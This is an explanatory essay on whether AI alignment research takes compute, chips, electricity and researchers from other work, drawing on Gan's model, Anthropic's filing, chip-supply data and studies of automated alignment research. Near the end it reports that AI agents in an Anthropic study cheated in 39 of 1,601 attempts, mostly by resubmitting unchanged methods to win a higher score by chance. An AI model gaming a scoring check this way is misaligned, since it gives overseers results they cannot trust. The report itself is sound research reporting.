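Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces the danger from then on. Half of what the laboratory learns at full speed needs no compute of its own, because researchers can learn by watching models that are already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research. If that share doubles from 5% to 10%, the laboratory learns about 21% faster.

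Gan divides the danger into two kinds. The first builds up month by month, because a model in use has repeated opportunities to cause harm. The second comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slower capability research exposes the world to the first kind for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time before the most capable models arrive.

Customers value both the amount of computing they get and the quality of the models, again with diminishing returns. An imagined regulator chooses the split that minimizes the probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would get over the takeoff period at full speed. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory.

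To see how the two sources of safety compute differ, suppose the laboratory wants to raise safety's share from 5% to 10%.

The company could take the five percentage points from customers, cutting their share of computing power from 45% to 40%. Capability research would keep its 50%, so every advance would still arrive on its original date. The value customers receive would fall to √(40/45) of its former level, a loss of 5.7%.

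Or it could take them from capability research, which goes from 50% to 45%. To find the new end date T, in months, note that total compute doubles every six months and the pace depends on its square root, so research capacity doubles every twelve. Under Gan's equations,

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / √(0.45/0.50) ≈ 2.93

This gives T ≈ 18.6, a delay of about 18 days. The delay is short because total compute keeps growing. After about four weeks, 45% of the larger total is the same number of chips as 50% of the original total.

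Customers lose in this case as well, because better models reach them later even though they keep their 45%. Gan also assumes that capability research stops at the end of the takeoff period and frees its chips, so a delay may make customers wait longer for those too. How much this hurts them depends on whether they can use the freed chips. The table shows the results for this example, using Gan's equations and baseline numbers.

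| | Full speed | Five points from customers | Five points from capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Safety research | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Customers | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| Takeoff period ends | month 18 | month 18 | month 18.6 |
| Service lost if customers can use all the freed chips | none | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Service lost if they can use none of them | none | 5.7% | about 6% |
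| Probability of catastrophe | 75% (assumed) | about 65% | about 63% |

Taking the five points of compute from capability research reduces the risk slightly more than taking them from customers. However, if customers can use all the freed chips, they lose nearly twice as much service when the compute comes from capability research. If they can use none of the freed chips, they lose about the same amount of service either way, so capability research is the better source.

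Somewhere between these cases the answer changes. In Gan's baseline it changes when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. That threshold applies to a laboratory that has already moved as much compute from customers to safety as the regulator's limit on lost service allows, at a constant rate. Capability research then has 50%, safety 14.8% and customers 35.2%. At that point, capability research is the cheaper source as long as the end of the takeoff period would raise the value of customers' service by less than about 34%. Their service grows with the square root of their share, so the share that would raise it by exactly 34% is

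0.352 × 1.343² ≈ 0.635

Customers' share of compute would range from 45%, their reference share, if they could use none of the freed chips, to 95% if they could use all of them. The threshold is well inside that range, and nobody knows which end is closer to the truth. Customers want more compute than Anthropic can supply, which suggests they would use much of the freed compute. But the company warns in its filing that if its needs change, it may hold rented equipment poorly suited to them.

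### What Anthropic's filing implies

Gan's baseline gives capability research half of all compute. Anthropic seems to give it more. According to the filing, serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to everything else. Gan calculates that once capability research gets more than 64% of compute, it is a cheaper source of extra safety compute than customers are, even if customers can use every freed chip. (This 64% is the share that capability research has now, and it is close to the 63.5% threshold only by coincidence.) Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research instead of from customers, whose access it already rations.

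The starting split matters so much because of diminishing returns. Taking five percentage points of compute from capability research slows it by 3.9% if it starts with 65%, and by 5.1% if it starts with 50%. In the first case, customers have only 30% of compute, and taking the five points from them instead would reduce their service by 8.7%. In the second, they have 45%, and the reduction would be 5.7%.

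The 73% also includes free access to Claude, Anthropic's internal use and safety research, though, so it doesn't settle the question. Tom's Hardware's lowest estimate without free access is 66%. Subtracting the roughly 4% that went to safety leaves about 62% for capability research and internal use together, just under the 64% at which the answer changes. If free access used no compute, that share would be about 69%. Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below 64%, in which case the answer would again depend on how much of the freed compute customers could use.

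Gan cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's share in 2025 was about 60%.

Gan tried several assumptions about diminishing returns, and they matter at least as much as the shares. If capability research advances in direct proportion to its compute, the threshold falls from 63.5% to 41.1%, and taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, even when customers can use none of the freed chips. If customers' returns diminish much faster than the square root implies, the threshold rises to about 240%. Because customers' share can't exceed 100%, taking compute from capability research then always sacrifices less. Nobody has measured any of these rates well enough to choose between the assumptions.

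### Where the probabilities come from

Gan took the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The project gave the number "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment will be. Gan also took the 18-month takeoff period from the example, along with a 40% chance of catastrophe under careful regulation. To set how productive safety research is, Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would be enough to lower the risk to 40%.

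The 65% and 63% in the table therefore follow from those guesses and aren't forecasts. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is far below 75% would also expect a smaller benefit from the same five points. Who should pay depends less on the guess. When Gan lowered the full-speed risk to 25%, the threshold stayed at 63.5%.

Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the paper's algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan directed this work, checked all the output and takes responsibility for it. The algebra is fairly easy to check by hand, at least for the simple cases. With the equations above and the formulas in the paper's appendix, readers can reproduce Gan's figure of a 57.7% risk when customers alone pay for a constant 14.8% safety share. The assumptions are harder to check, and checking the algebra would not reveal a mistake in them.

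In the model, the timing of safety research matters as well as its total amount. Customers lose less when the laboratory takes compute from them early, while models are weaker and total compute is small, and whatever researchers learn early reduces all the later danger. The best plan Gan found that takes compute only from customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, then cuts that share in steps until it is back at 5% halfway through the rise in capability. This plan lowers the risk to 51%, compared with 57.7% for a constant safety share with the same loss to customers.

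### Plans to take compute from capability research

Some people want safety research to displace capability research. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" the most advanced AI. The AI Futures Project responded with a set of proposals, one of which would require each company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

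Compared with Gan's reference split, capability research would lose 45 percentage points of compute, of which 25 would go to customers and 20 to safety research. The AI Futures Project says either minimum could slow capability research on its own if the government set it high enough. It wants both so that companies can keep earning money while they do more safety work.

By Gan's equations, cutting capability research's share of compute from 50% to 5% would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33. The period would last about 28 months if safety research also advanced capability about as much as another 5% of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes. The project uses its own model of AI progress, so its forecasts may differ from these figures. If total compute doubled every six months, capability research would have as much compute as it started with after about 20 months,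 even with a tenth of its former share.

A company could get around the 25% minimum by calling its capability research safety research. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results of everything they run on the safety compute, and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research. It would rise once auditors had seen the rule work.

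The project acknowledges drawbacks. Companies might keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. A fixed percentage would also gain most of its extra time early in the takeoff period, but according to the project, the world most needs that time near the end, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with alignment.

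On this last point the AI Futures Project disagrees with Gan, whose best plans put safety research early. They differ in how they expect the productivity of safety research to change. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff period. Gan shows that this productivity would have to rise more than about threefold over the period before it could make sense to keep increasing safety's share of computing power relative to customers' share. The AI Futures Project doesn't give a figure for how much AI will improve alignment research, but a rise of that size seems quite possible if AI can do most of the research by the end of the period.

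Dean and Larsen have since proposed a less drastic split. Their illustration, from November 2026, cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, with 51% going to customers and 29% to everything else. Romeo Dean also worked on the AI Futures Project's proposals, so the two plans aren't independent.

Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic spent a third of its research compute budget on safety, that would be about $4 billion a year at early 2026 spending rates, compared with about $0.7 billion now.

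Supporters of these plans and critics of alignment spending both expect that moving chips out of capability research will slow it down. The critics see the slower progress as the drawback of safety work, while the supporters see it as the source of much of the benefit. Better figures on compute wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it depends on how dangerous faster progress would be.

So far no government has imposed such a rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to monitor their models and accept independent auditors. Gan points out that it sets aside no compute for safety research. A company that cut its capability research alone would risk falling behind its rivals. The newsletter thezvi concludes from Anthropic's S-1 that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.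 It also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own AI research. A company that believes this has a strong reason to protect its capability teams and, when its safety teams need more chips, to take them first from those used to serve customers.

Outsiders could check what companies do in practice if companies published how they divide their compute from one quarter to the next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track this and that governments set up confidential systems for reporting it, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals could show whether safety's share was rising, but not which teams had lost compute as a result. Estimating a displacement rate would require figures for a single company before and after it gave its safety teams more compute,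 along with some idea of what it would have done otherwise.

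## Whether alignment competes for chips, data centres and electricity

In 2026, AI companies have to ration computing power between teams because the world makes too few AI chips and has too few data centres with the power to run them. A critic could blame alignment researchers for using chips that other people need, and they do use scarce chips. The critic could also argue that the money spent on alignment should have built chip factories instead, but that argument is very weak.

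### From the chip factory to the grid

An AI chip combines parts from different factories. One kind of factory prints circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cuts them into logic dies, which do the calculating. Another makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the dies. A packaging plant then joins the two, usually with CoWoS, a process owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging have all been in tight supply since 2023.

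Some inputs to AI chips have been in shorter supply than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The other dies went into products such as phones and laptops. AI chip designers could therefore get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but they were bidding mostly against one another for packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

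TSMC makes most of the advanced dies. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was working hard to narrow a big gap between demand and supply. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, which it can pay for with cash from its business. It is building about 20 factories at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC can add some capacity sooner by converting older production lines, but a new generation of chips takes five to seven years to develop and bring to full production.

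Packaging capacity can expand faster. In July Wei said that a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more dies. But the research firm TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand for CoWoS to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), which cites that estimate, concludes that memory is now the tightest limit.

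SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, warns that the memory shortage could last through 2030. Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said in March that the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20% short of demand, and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026). New plants from Samsung and Micron won't start production until about 2028.

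A company that sells memory has a reason to talk up a shortage, since worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which doesn't sell memory, forecasts only a shortage of high-bandwidth memory until at least the end of 2027 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. SK Hynix's accounts do support the claim that supply can't respond quickly. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 80% of its revenue, and if rivals could have added capacity within a few months, they would probably have done so and brought prices down.

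Finished chips need a data centre with power. Buckner, in *AI Data Center Growth Is Now a Power Infrastructure Problem*, calls power the binding constraint, the one that sets the pace for everything else. Elon Musk predicted early in 2026 that the industry would soon make more chips than it could turn on, according to *Inside the race to rebuild AI data centers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough energy but can't connect new data centres and power plants to the grid fast enough. Grid operators study projects in order of arrival before connecting them. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

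*The Goal*, from the energy analyst's newsletter On Energy, disagrees, arguing that if power were the tighter limit, unused chips would be piling up in warehouses and owners would be replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Instead, customers are renting old chips again at more than the original price. This is better evidence than Musk's prediction, so chips were probably the tighter limit overall in 2026, even if a lack of power delayed many individual sites.

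The power limit won't ease quickly either. A data centre developer can install fuel cells or small gas engines in 18 to 24 months, but *The IEA Weighs in* gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA. Technology companies pay for most of the data centres, but the IEA says they now need outside investors because they can no longer cover the cost alone.

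China's shortage is more severe. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, which covered the leaked remarks, puts Huawei's expected output for the year at 750,000 chips for all Chinese AI companies. Liang had an interest in blaming chips for DeepSeek's position, but American export controls do limit what Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, and Huawei can't yet make up the difference.

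Alignment research can't explain a gap of that size. Liang was 184,000 chips short, which is about a quarter of Huawei's output, and there's no sign that alignment researchers use anything like that many. A critic could more reasonably blame people who favour export controls for safety reasons. Transformer itself argues for tighter controls, partly on the grounds that Chinese companies have worse safety practices. But this is a complaint about policy, and it would apply equally if nobody did alignment research.

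### Whether alignment money could have built chip factories

Alignment and chip factories mostly have different funders. TSMC and SK Hynix pay for new factories from their own profits. The charities that fund alignment have never financed chip factories and couldn't afford many. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company's latest $100 billion for Arizona would probably build four or more plants, which is up to $25 billion each. Donors and governments give AI safety perhaps $400 million a year at most, so a $25 billion plant would equal about 60 years of that funding.

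Chip makers aren't short of money. SK Hynix plans to return 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to its shareholders, two and a half times the minimum it plans to spend on capacity this year. Much of that cash comes from a one-off investment gain, but the company could have spent it on factories if a lack of money were limiting its expansion.

Chip makers also hold back because they might build too much. Wei told analysts that he believes each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts add up to more than real demand. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since the middle of 2026, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. A donation wouldn't remove the risk of overbuilding or get a factory built much faster.

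AI companies are the main case where the same budget could pay for either alignment or chips. But most of a company's spending on safety compute already goes to renting or buying chips and data centres. If Anthropic moved its safety compute to capability research, it would still be paying for the same chips.

Governments fund both chip factories and safety research, so they could in principle move money from one to the other. The main American chip subsidy law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, provided $39 billion for manufacturing over five fiscal years. The National Science Foundation's programme for AI safety research had $15 million of public money over two years, not counting Open Philanthropy's contribution.

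$39 billion / 5 years = $7.8 billion a year

$15 million / 2 years = $7.5 million a year

$7.8 billion / $7.5 million ≈ 1,040

If Congress had cancelled the safety programme and given its public funding to chip makers, the Act's subsidy for chip factories would have grown by about 0.1%. That $7.5 million a year would cover roughly an hour of TSMC's capital spending.

This ratio leaves out other public money for AI safety, such as the budgets of government institutes that test AI models. If Congress also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the $100 million a year that Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would authorize, the ratio would still be about 73. The ratio also leaves out the Act's tax credit for chip factories, which would raise it.

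### What alignment's use of chips costs others

The complaint about scarce chips has more merit, because manufacturers can't make many more chips within a month. Other users lose less the longer suppliers have had to respond. The table applies the displacement formula, e_D / (e_S + e_D), with the elasticity of the other buyers' demand, e_D, set at 1 and the elasticity of supply, e_S, rising over time. These values are illustrative and chosen to fit the construction times above, because there are no good measurements. In the short run e_S is slightly above zero, since owners can keep old chips running for longer when prices rise. It is higher after five years or more, when manufacturers can finish new factories and utilities can connect new power plants.

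The last column assumes that safety research uses 2% of the world's AI compute, which is slightly more than the earlier estimate suggests.

| Time for suppliers to respond | Assumed e_S | Displacement rate | Loss to all other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| Two to three years | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.3% |
| Five years or more | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5% |

In the short run, then, alignment displaces other uses almost one for one. This result hardly depends on e_D, the other buyers' sensitivity to price. Halving e_D would lower the short-run displacement rate only from 0.95 to 0.91, while the long-run rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. Whether chips or power is the tighter limit is disputed, but this also matters little here because neither can expand within a few months.

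Some of the loss falls on people outside AI. Memory makers have been moving production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which has raised prices for computers and phones. In February the research firm Gartner forecast that PC shipments would fall by 10.4% and smartphone shipments by 8.4% in 2026 because of higher memory prices. When an alignment team's demand for chips adds to this pressure, it displaces some purchases of computers and phones, so capability research loses less than the table shows.

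The formula also assumes that the highest bidder gets the chips, which is not always true. Wei said that TSMC doesn't suddenly multiply its prices in a shortage, but works with customers to allocate wafers among them. When a supplier rations its output like this, some buyers have to wait. These are probably the smaller ones, because large AI companies have contracts for years ahead.

Alignment research takes very little electricity from other users. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Even if every data centre ran nothing but AI, and safety research used 2% of that electricity, it would account for only 0.06% of the world's total. Alignment teams also don't need to queue for their own grid connections, since they mostly use part of a data centre that a company would have built anyway.

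Defenders of alignment spending could reply that safety teams help pay for new capacity. This is partly true, because chip makers build in response to orders. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes a market analyst, Zavier Wong, who expected chip makers to be affected quickly if the biggest buyers slowed their spending.

Safety research accounts for a very small part of AI companies' chip orders. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that revenue came from AI, and safety research accounted for 2% of it, safety would provide about 1.3% of TSMC's revenue. The same share of TSMC's capital budget is about $0.8 billion, or five days of capital spending. These figures are probably too high, because an AI company that can't meet its customers'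 demand would likely order just as many chips if it had no safety team.

The formula already includes any capacity that these orders pay for. Other users would end up with more chips than before only if larger production made each chip cheaper. If costs fell by a fifth each time total output doubled, which is a generous assumption, orders for safety work, at 2% of output, would cut the cost of a chip by about 0.6%, and only after the new factories had opened.

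## Whether alignment draws researchers from other work

Good researchers may be scarcer than money. A donor can double a grant in an afternoon, but a doctorate in science or engineering takes four to eight years after a first degree. Until more people finish training, extra money for alignment can only raise the pay of people who already have the skills or move them from one job to another.

### Higher pay or more researchers

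Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explains the problem with simple arithmetic. If people are the only input, spending on research, E, is the number of researchers, N, times their average wage, w:

E = N × w

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each earn $200,000, and donors add $2 million a year to the $20 million it already spends. If ten more people with the right skills are available at the same pay, the field grows to 110. If nobody else is available, employers compete for the same 100 people and average pay rises to $220,000. Spending rises by 10% in both cases, but the field does more research only if it hires the extra ten.

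Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect by comparing US federal spending on research and development with scientists' and engineers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a large monthly US government survey of households. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Much federal research money went to defence in those years, so Goolsbee could check whether wages rose most in the jobs that defence projects needed.

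Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% relative to the size of the economy. Romer reports estimates by Goolsbee suggesting that this increase raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Wages also rose for electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers. They did not rise for civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, so a general rise in engineers' pay is unlikely to explain the gains.

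If a laboratory spends its whole budget on physicists, and the budget grows by 11% while their pay rises by 6.2%, it can employ only 4.5% more of them (1.11 / 1.062 ≈ 1.045). More than half of the extra money goes into higher pay. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. He also found a form of crowding out, because firms without federal money had to pay the higher wages too and could afford less research of their own.

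A later study of defence research found the opposite effect on private research. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes its main result, that 10% more government-funded research in an industry or firm led to 4.3% more privately funded research there. The study used data on industries in several rich countries and on French firms. Employment rose along with labour costs. Both studies could be right, since an industry can hire more researchers by taking them from other industries.

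Goolsbee's result applies only partly to alignment. The American government funded a large fraction of the country's research, so its budget could change physicists' pay nationwide. Alignment funders are small next to the companies competing for AI researchers, so they probably have almost no effect on what those researchers earn in general. They can still displace other work because, by the displacement formula, a small employer facing a fixed supply of researchers draws nearly everyone it hires from other work, even if wages hardly change.

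Pay is more likely to rise for experienced alignment researchers, because much of the competition to hire them comes from safety groups. Resolution, a research organisation founded in 2026, has $160 million and aims to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time people. That is $2 million to $4 million per position, although the money presumably has to last several years and pay for a lot of computing. Its staff includes people who were already prominent in AI safety. When Resolution hires such a person from another safety group, it takes a researcher from that group rather than from capability research.

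Alignment research also spends a larger share of its money on machines than the research Goolsbee studied. Salaries made up most research spending in his data, and equipment made up only 5% to 7% of it at American universities in the 1990s. If half of an alignment grant pays for computing, at most half can go to higher wages.

The supply of researchers does respond in time. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural science and engineering in the mid-1980s and 19,000 in 1995. According to Romer's figures, people who weren't American citizens earned about 4,500 of the extra 6,500. This made researchers less scarce in the United States within a decade, but the gain for the world was smaller if some of these noncitizens would have become scientists in their own countries anyway.

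### How many people work on safety

AI companies don't publish the size of their safety teams. When they refused to tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Olson reports that the firm found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

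Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It counted alignment researchers, security staff and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Some of these people might not be employees. But the search would have missed anyone whose public profile didn't mention safety.

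OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks", and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but it is hard to test without a count from Anthropic, because a company can say this about almost any number of people.

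Safety's share of researchers is also higher than 3.4%, because the 11,000 employees include lawyers, salespeople and accountants. If a third of them did research, the 373 safety staff would equal about 10% of the researchers.

A public tally of the worldwide field from September 2025 listed organisations that work on AI safety, estimated how many people each had working on it, and gave the total in full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one. The table shows this total beside Glass.ai's count, which used a different method.

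| Count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai, March 2026 | Safety-related staff at four AI companies | 373 |
| Worldwide tally, 2025: technical | Research on alignment, model testing, AI security and similar subjects | about 600 |
| Worldwide tally, 2025: other | Policy, governance and advocacy | about 500 |

Adding 373 to the worldwide figures would count many people twice, since the tally already includes teams at AI companies. The two counts also differ on the size of those teams. The tally has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, about a third of Glass.ai's 119, and 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain the whole gap, so most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety work.

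The tally probably misses many people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that it counted 10 technical staff in his group when the true number was about 18. He added that many academics do safety research without working for anything called a safety organisation. But the tally also includes some people whose work has little to do with alignment.

The 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy contribute little to crowding out, because few of them would otherwise be training AI models. The technical group has doubled from about 300 in 2022, growing by about 100 people a year. Even if all of these recruits had come from capability research, that would be a small loss to the leading AI companies, which together employ more than 17,000 people. The loss could matter more if the recruits were unusually good.

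### Where the researchers would otherwise have worked

Nobody seems to have published a systematic survey of what alignment researchers did before entering the field. The best data on their career moves come from training programmes, particularly MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and non-profits.

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years and, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* describes the program's 2024 survey, in which 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, including 29% who did so independently. Only one said they worked on AI capabilities, though later replies raised the count to three. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from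 a very large body of data, and one of those two also did alignment work.

These results probably make the programme look better than it is, because only 46% of the alumni replied and people who had left the field had less reason to. If one in five of the alumni who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the true share of alumni doing so would be about 11% instead of 1.4%. A 2025 survey with 123 respondents has the same weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful and engaged alumni were much more likely to answer it.

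A bigger difficulty is that a graduate's job doesn't show what they would have done without the programme. Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows end up in safety, and that 40 of those 80 would have worked there anyway. If 20 of the other 40 would have gone into capability research and 20 into finance or physics, the programme adds 40 people to safety and takes 20 from capability research, a displacement rate of 0.5. If all 40 would have gone into finance or physics, the rate is 0, and the surveys are consistent with either case.

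Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better answer, because the two groups should be alike in most other ways. MATS began reviewing its applications centrally with its summer 2026 group, which should make this comparison easier in a few years.

Training programmes may also supply people to capability research. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time and, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, is moving to three fellowships a year. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships of all kinds in 2026. That is about twenty times the yearly growth of the technical field, though some fellows will attend more than one programme or go back to university. Unless safety groups start hiring much faster, many of these people will have to find other work, and AI companies are an obvious place to look. If they took capability jobs there,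 alignment funding would have paid for their training.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Both can be true if the shortage is of experienced people. A recent fellow can run an experiment someone else designed, but learning to choose which experiments are worth running usually takes longer.

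There is even less public data on pay than on careers. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. That annual rate of $60,000 is well below what AI companies pay engineers, so few fellows can have joined for the money. Anthropic paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour in its study of automated research, described below, equivalent to about $300,000 a year, but this was a fee for a short task. There are no good public figures comparing pay for alignment and capability jobs at the same company for people with the same experience.

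The pay gap between alignment and capability jobs affects who would move. If alignment jobs pay less, the people who take them probably care about the subject, and a somewhat larger budget might attract few committed capability researchers. Moving is much easier where both jobs pay the same and are in the same building.

### The engineers Anthropic reassigned

Companies can also reassign staff. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This is one of the clearest documented cases of staff leaving other work for work that might count as safety under a broad definition.

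Anthropic moved engineers from product work to security, reliability and privacy. Security engineers keep thieves out of a company's systems, reliability engineers keep its services running, and privacy engineers protect users' data. Anthropic would need all three even if its models always did exactly what people intended, so this isn't a case of alignment research drawing people away. Because the engineers came from product work, customers may have waited longer for new features while capability research carried on as before.

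The move shows how much headcounts depend on definitions. If all 150 started to count as safety staff, Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic would rise from 119 to 269 with no additional alignment researchers. The company's later transfer of staff away from model training is closer to what critics describe, since some of those people went to alignment.

### When AI agents do the research

Both the shortage of people and the competition for them could ease if AI agents did more of the work. Wen and colleagues tested agents on a standard alignment problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude reached 0.97 within five days,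 for about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

When the researchers first tried one of the agents' best ideas with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had applied the idea badly.

In a larger study that followed in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small AI models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, which all five agents could see before they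 tried again.

Each behaviour had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the product of the fractions. A method that closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gap scores about 0.43, and one that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 scores 0. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring another. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

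The agents made progress on all ten behaviours. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers reported no results from those attempts.

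For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was far from even, because the humans submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat it as a direct comparison, and that picking the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result. The agents' advantage also depends heavily on which human score is used. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than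 the best human one.

It is also unclear how much direction the agents need. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. But Wen and colleagues got much faster progress when they gave each agent a different direction to explore. The two studies used different problems and different Claude models, so either result may not generalize.

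Still, an agent cost far less than a human researcher, at about $4 an hour in model use against $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day. These figures exclude the chips used to train the small models, but 150 half-hour attempts need only 75 chip-hours, which a thousand-chip cluster could supply in under five minutes.

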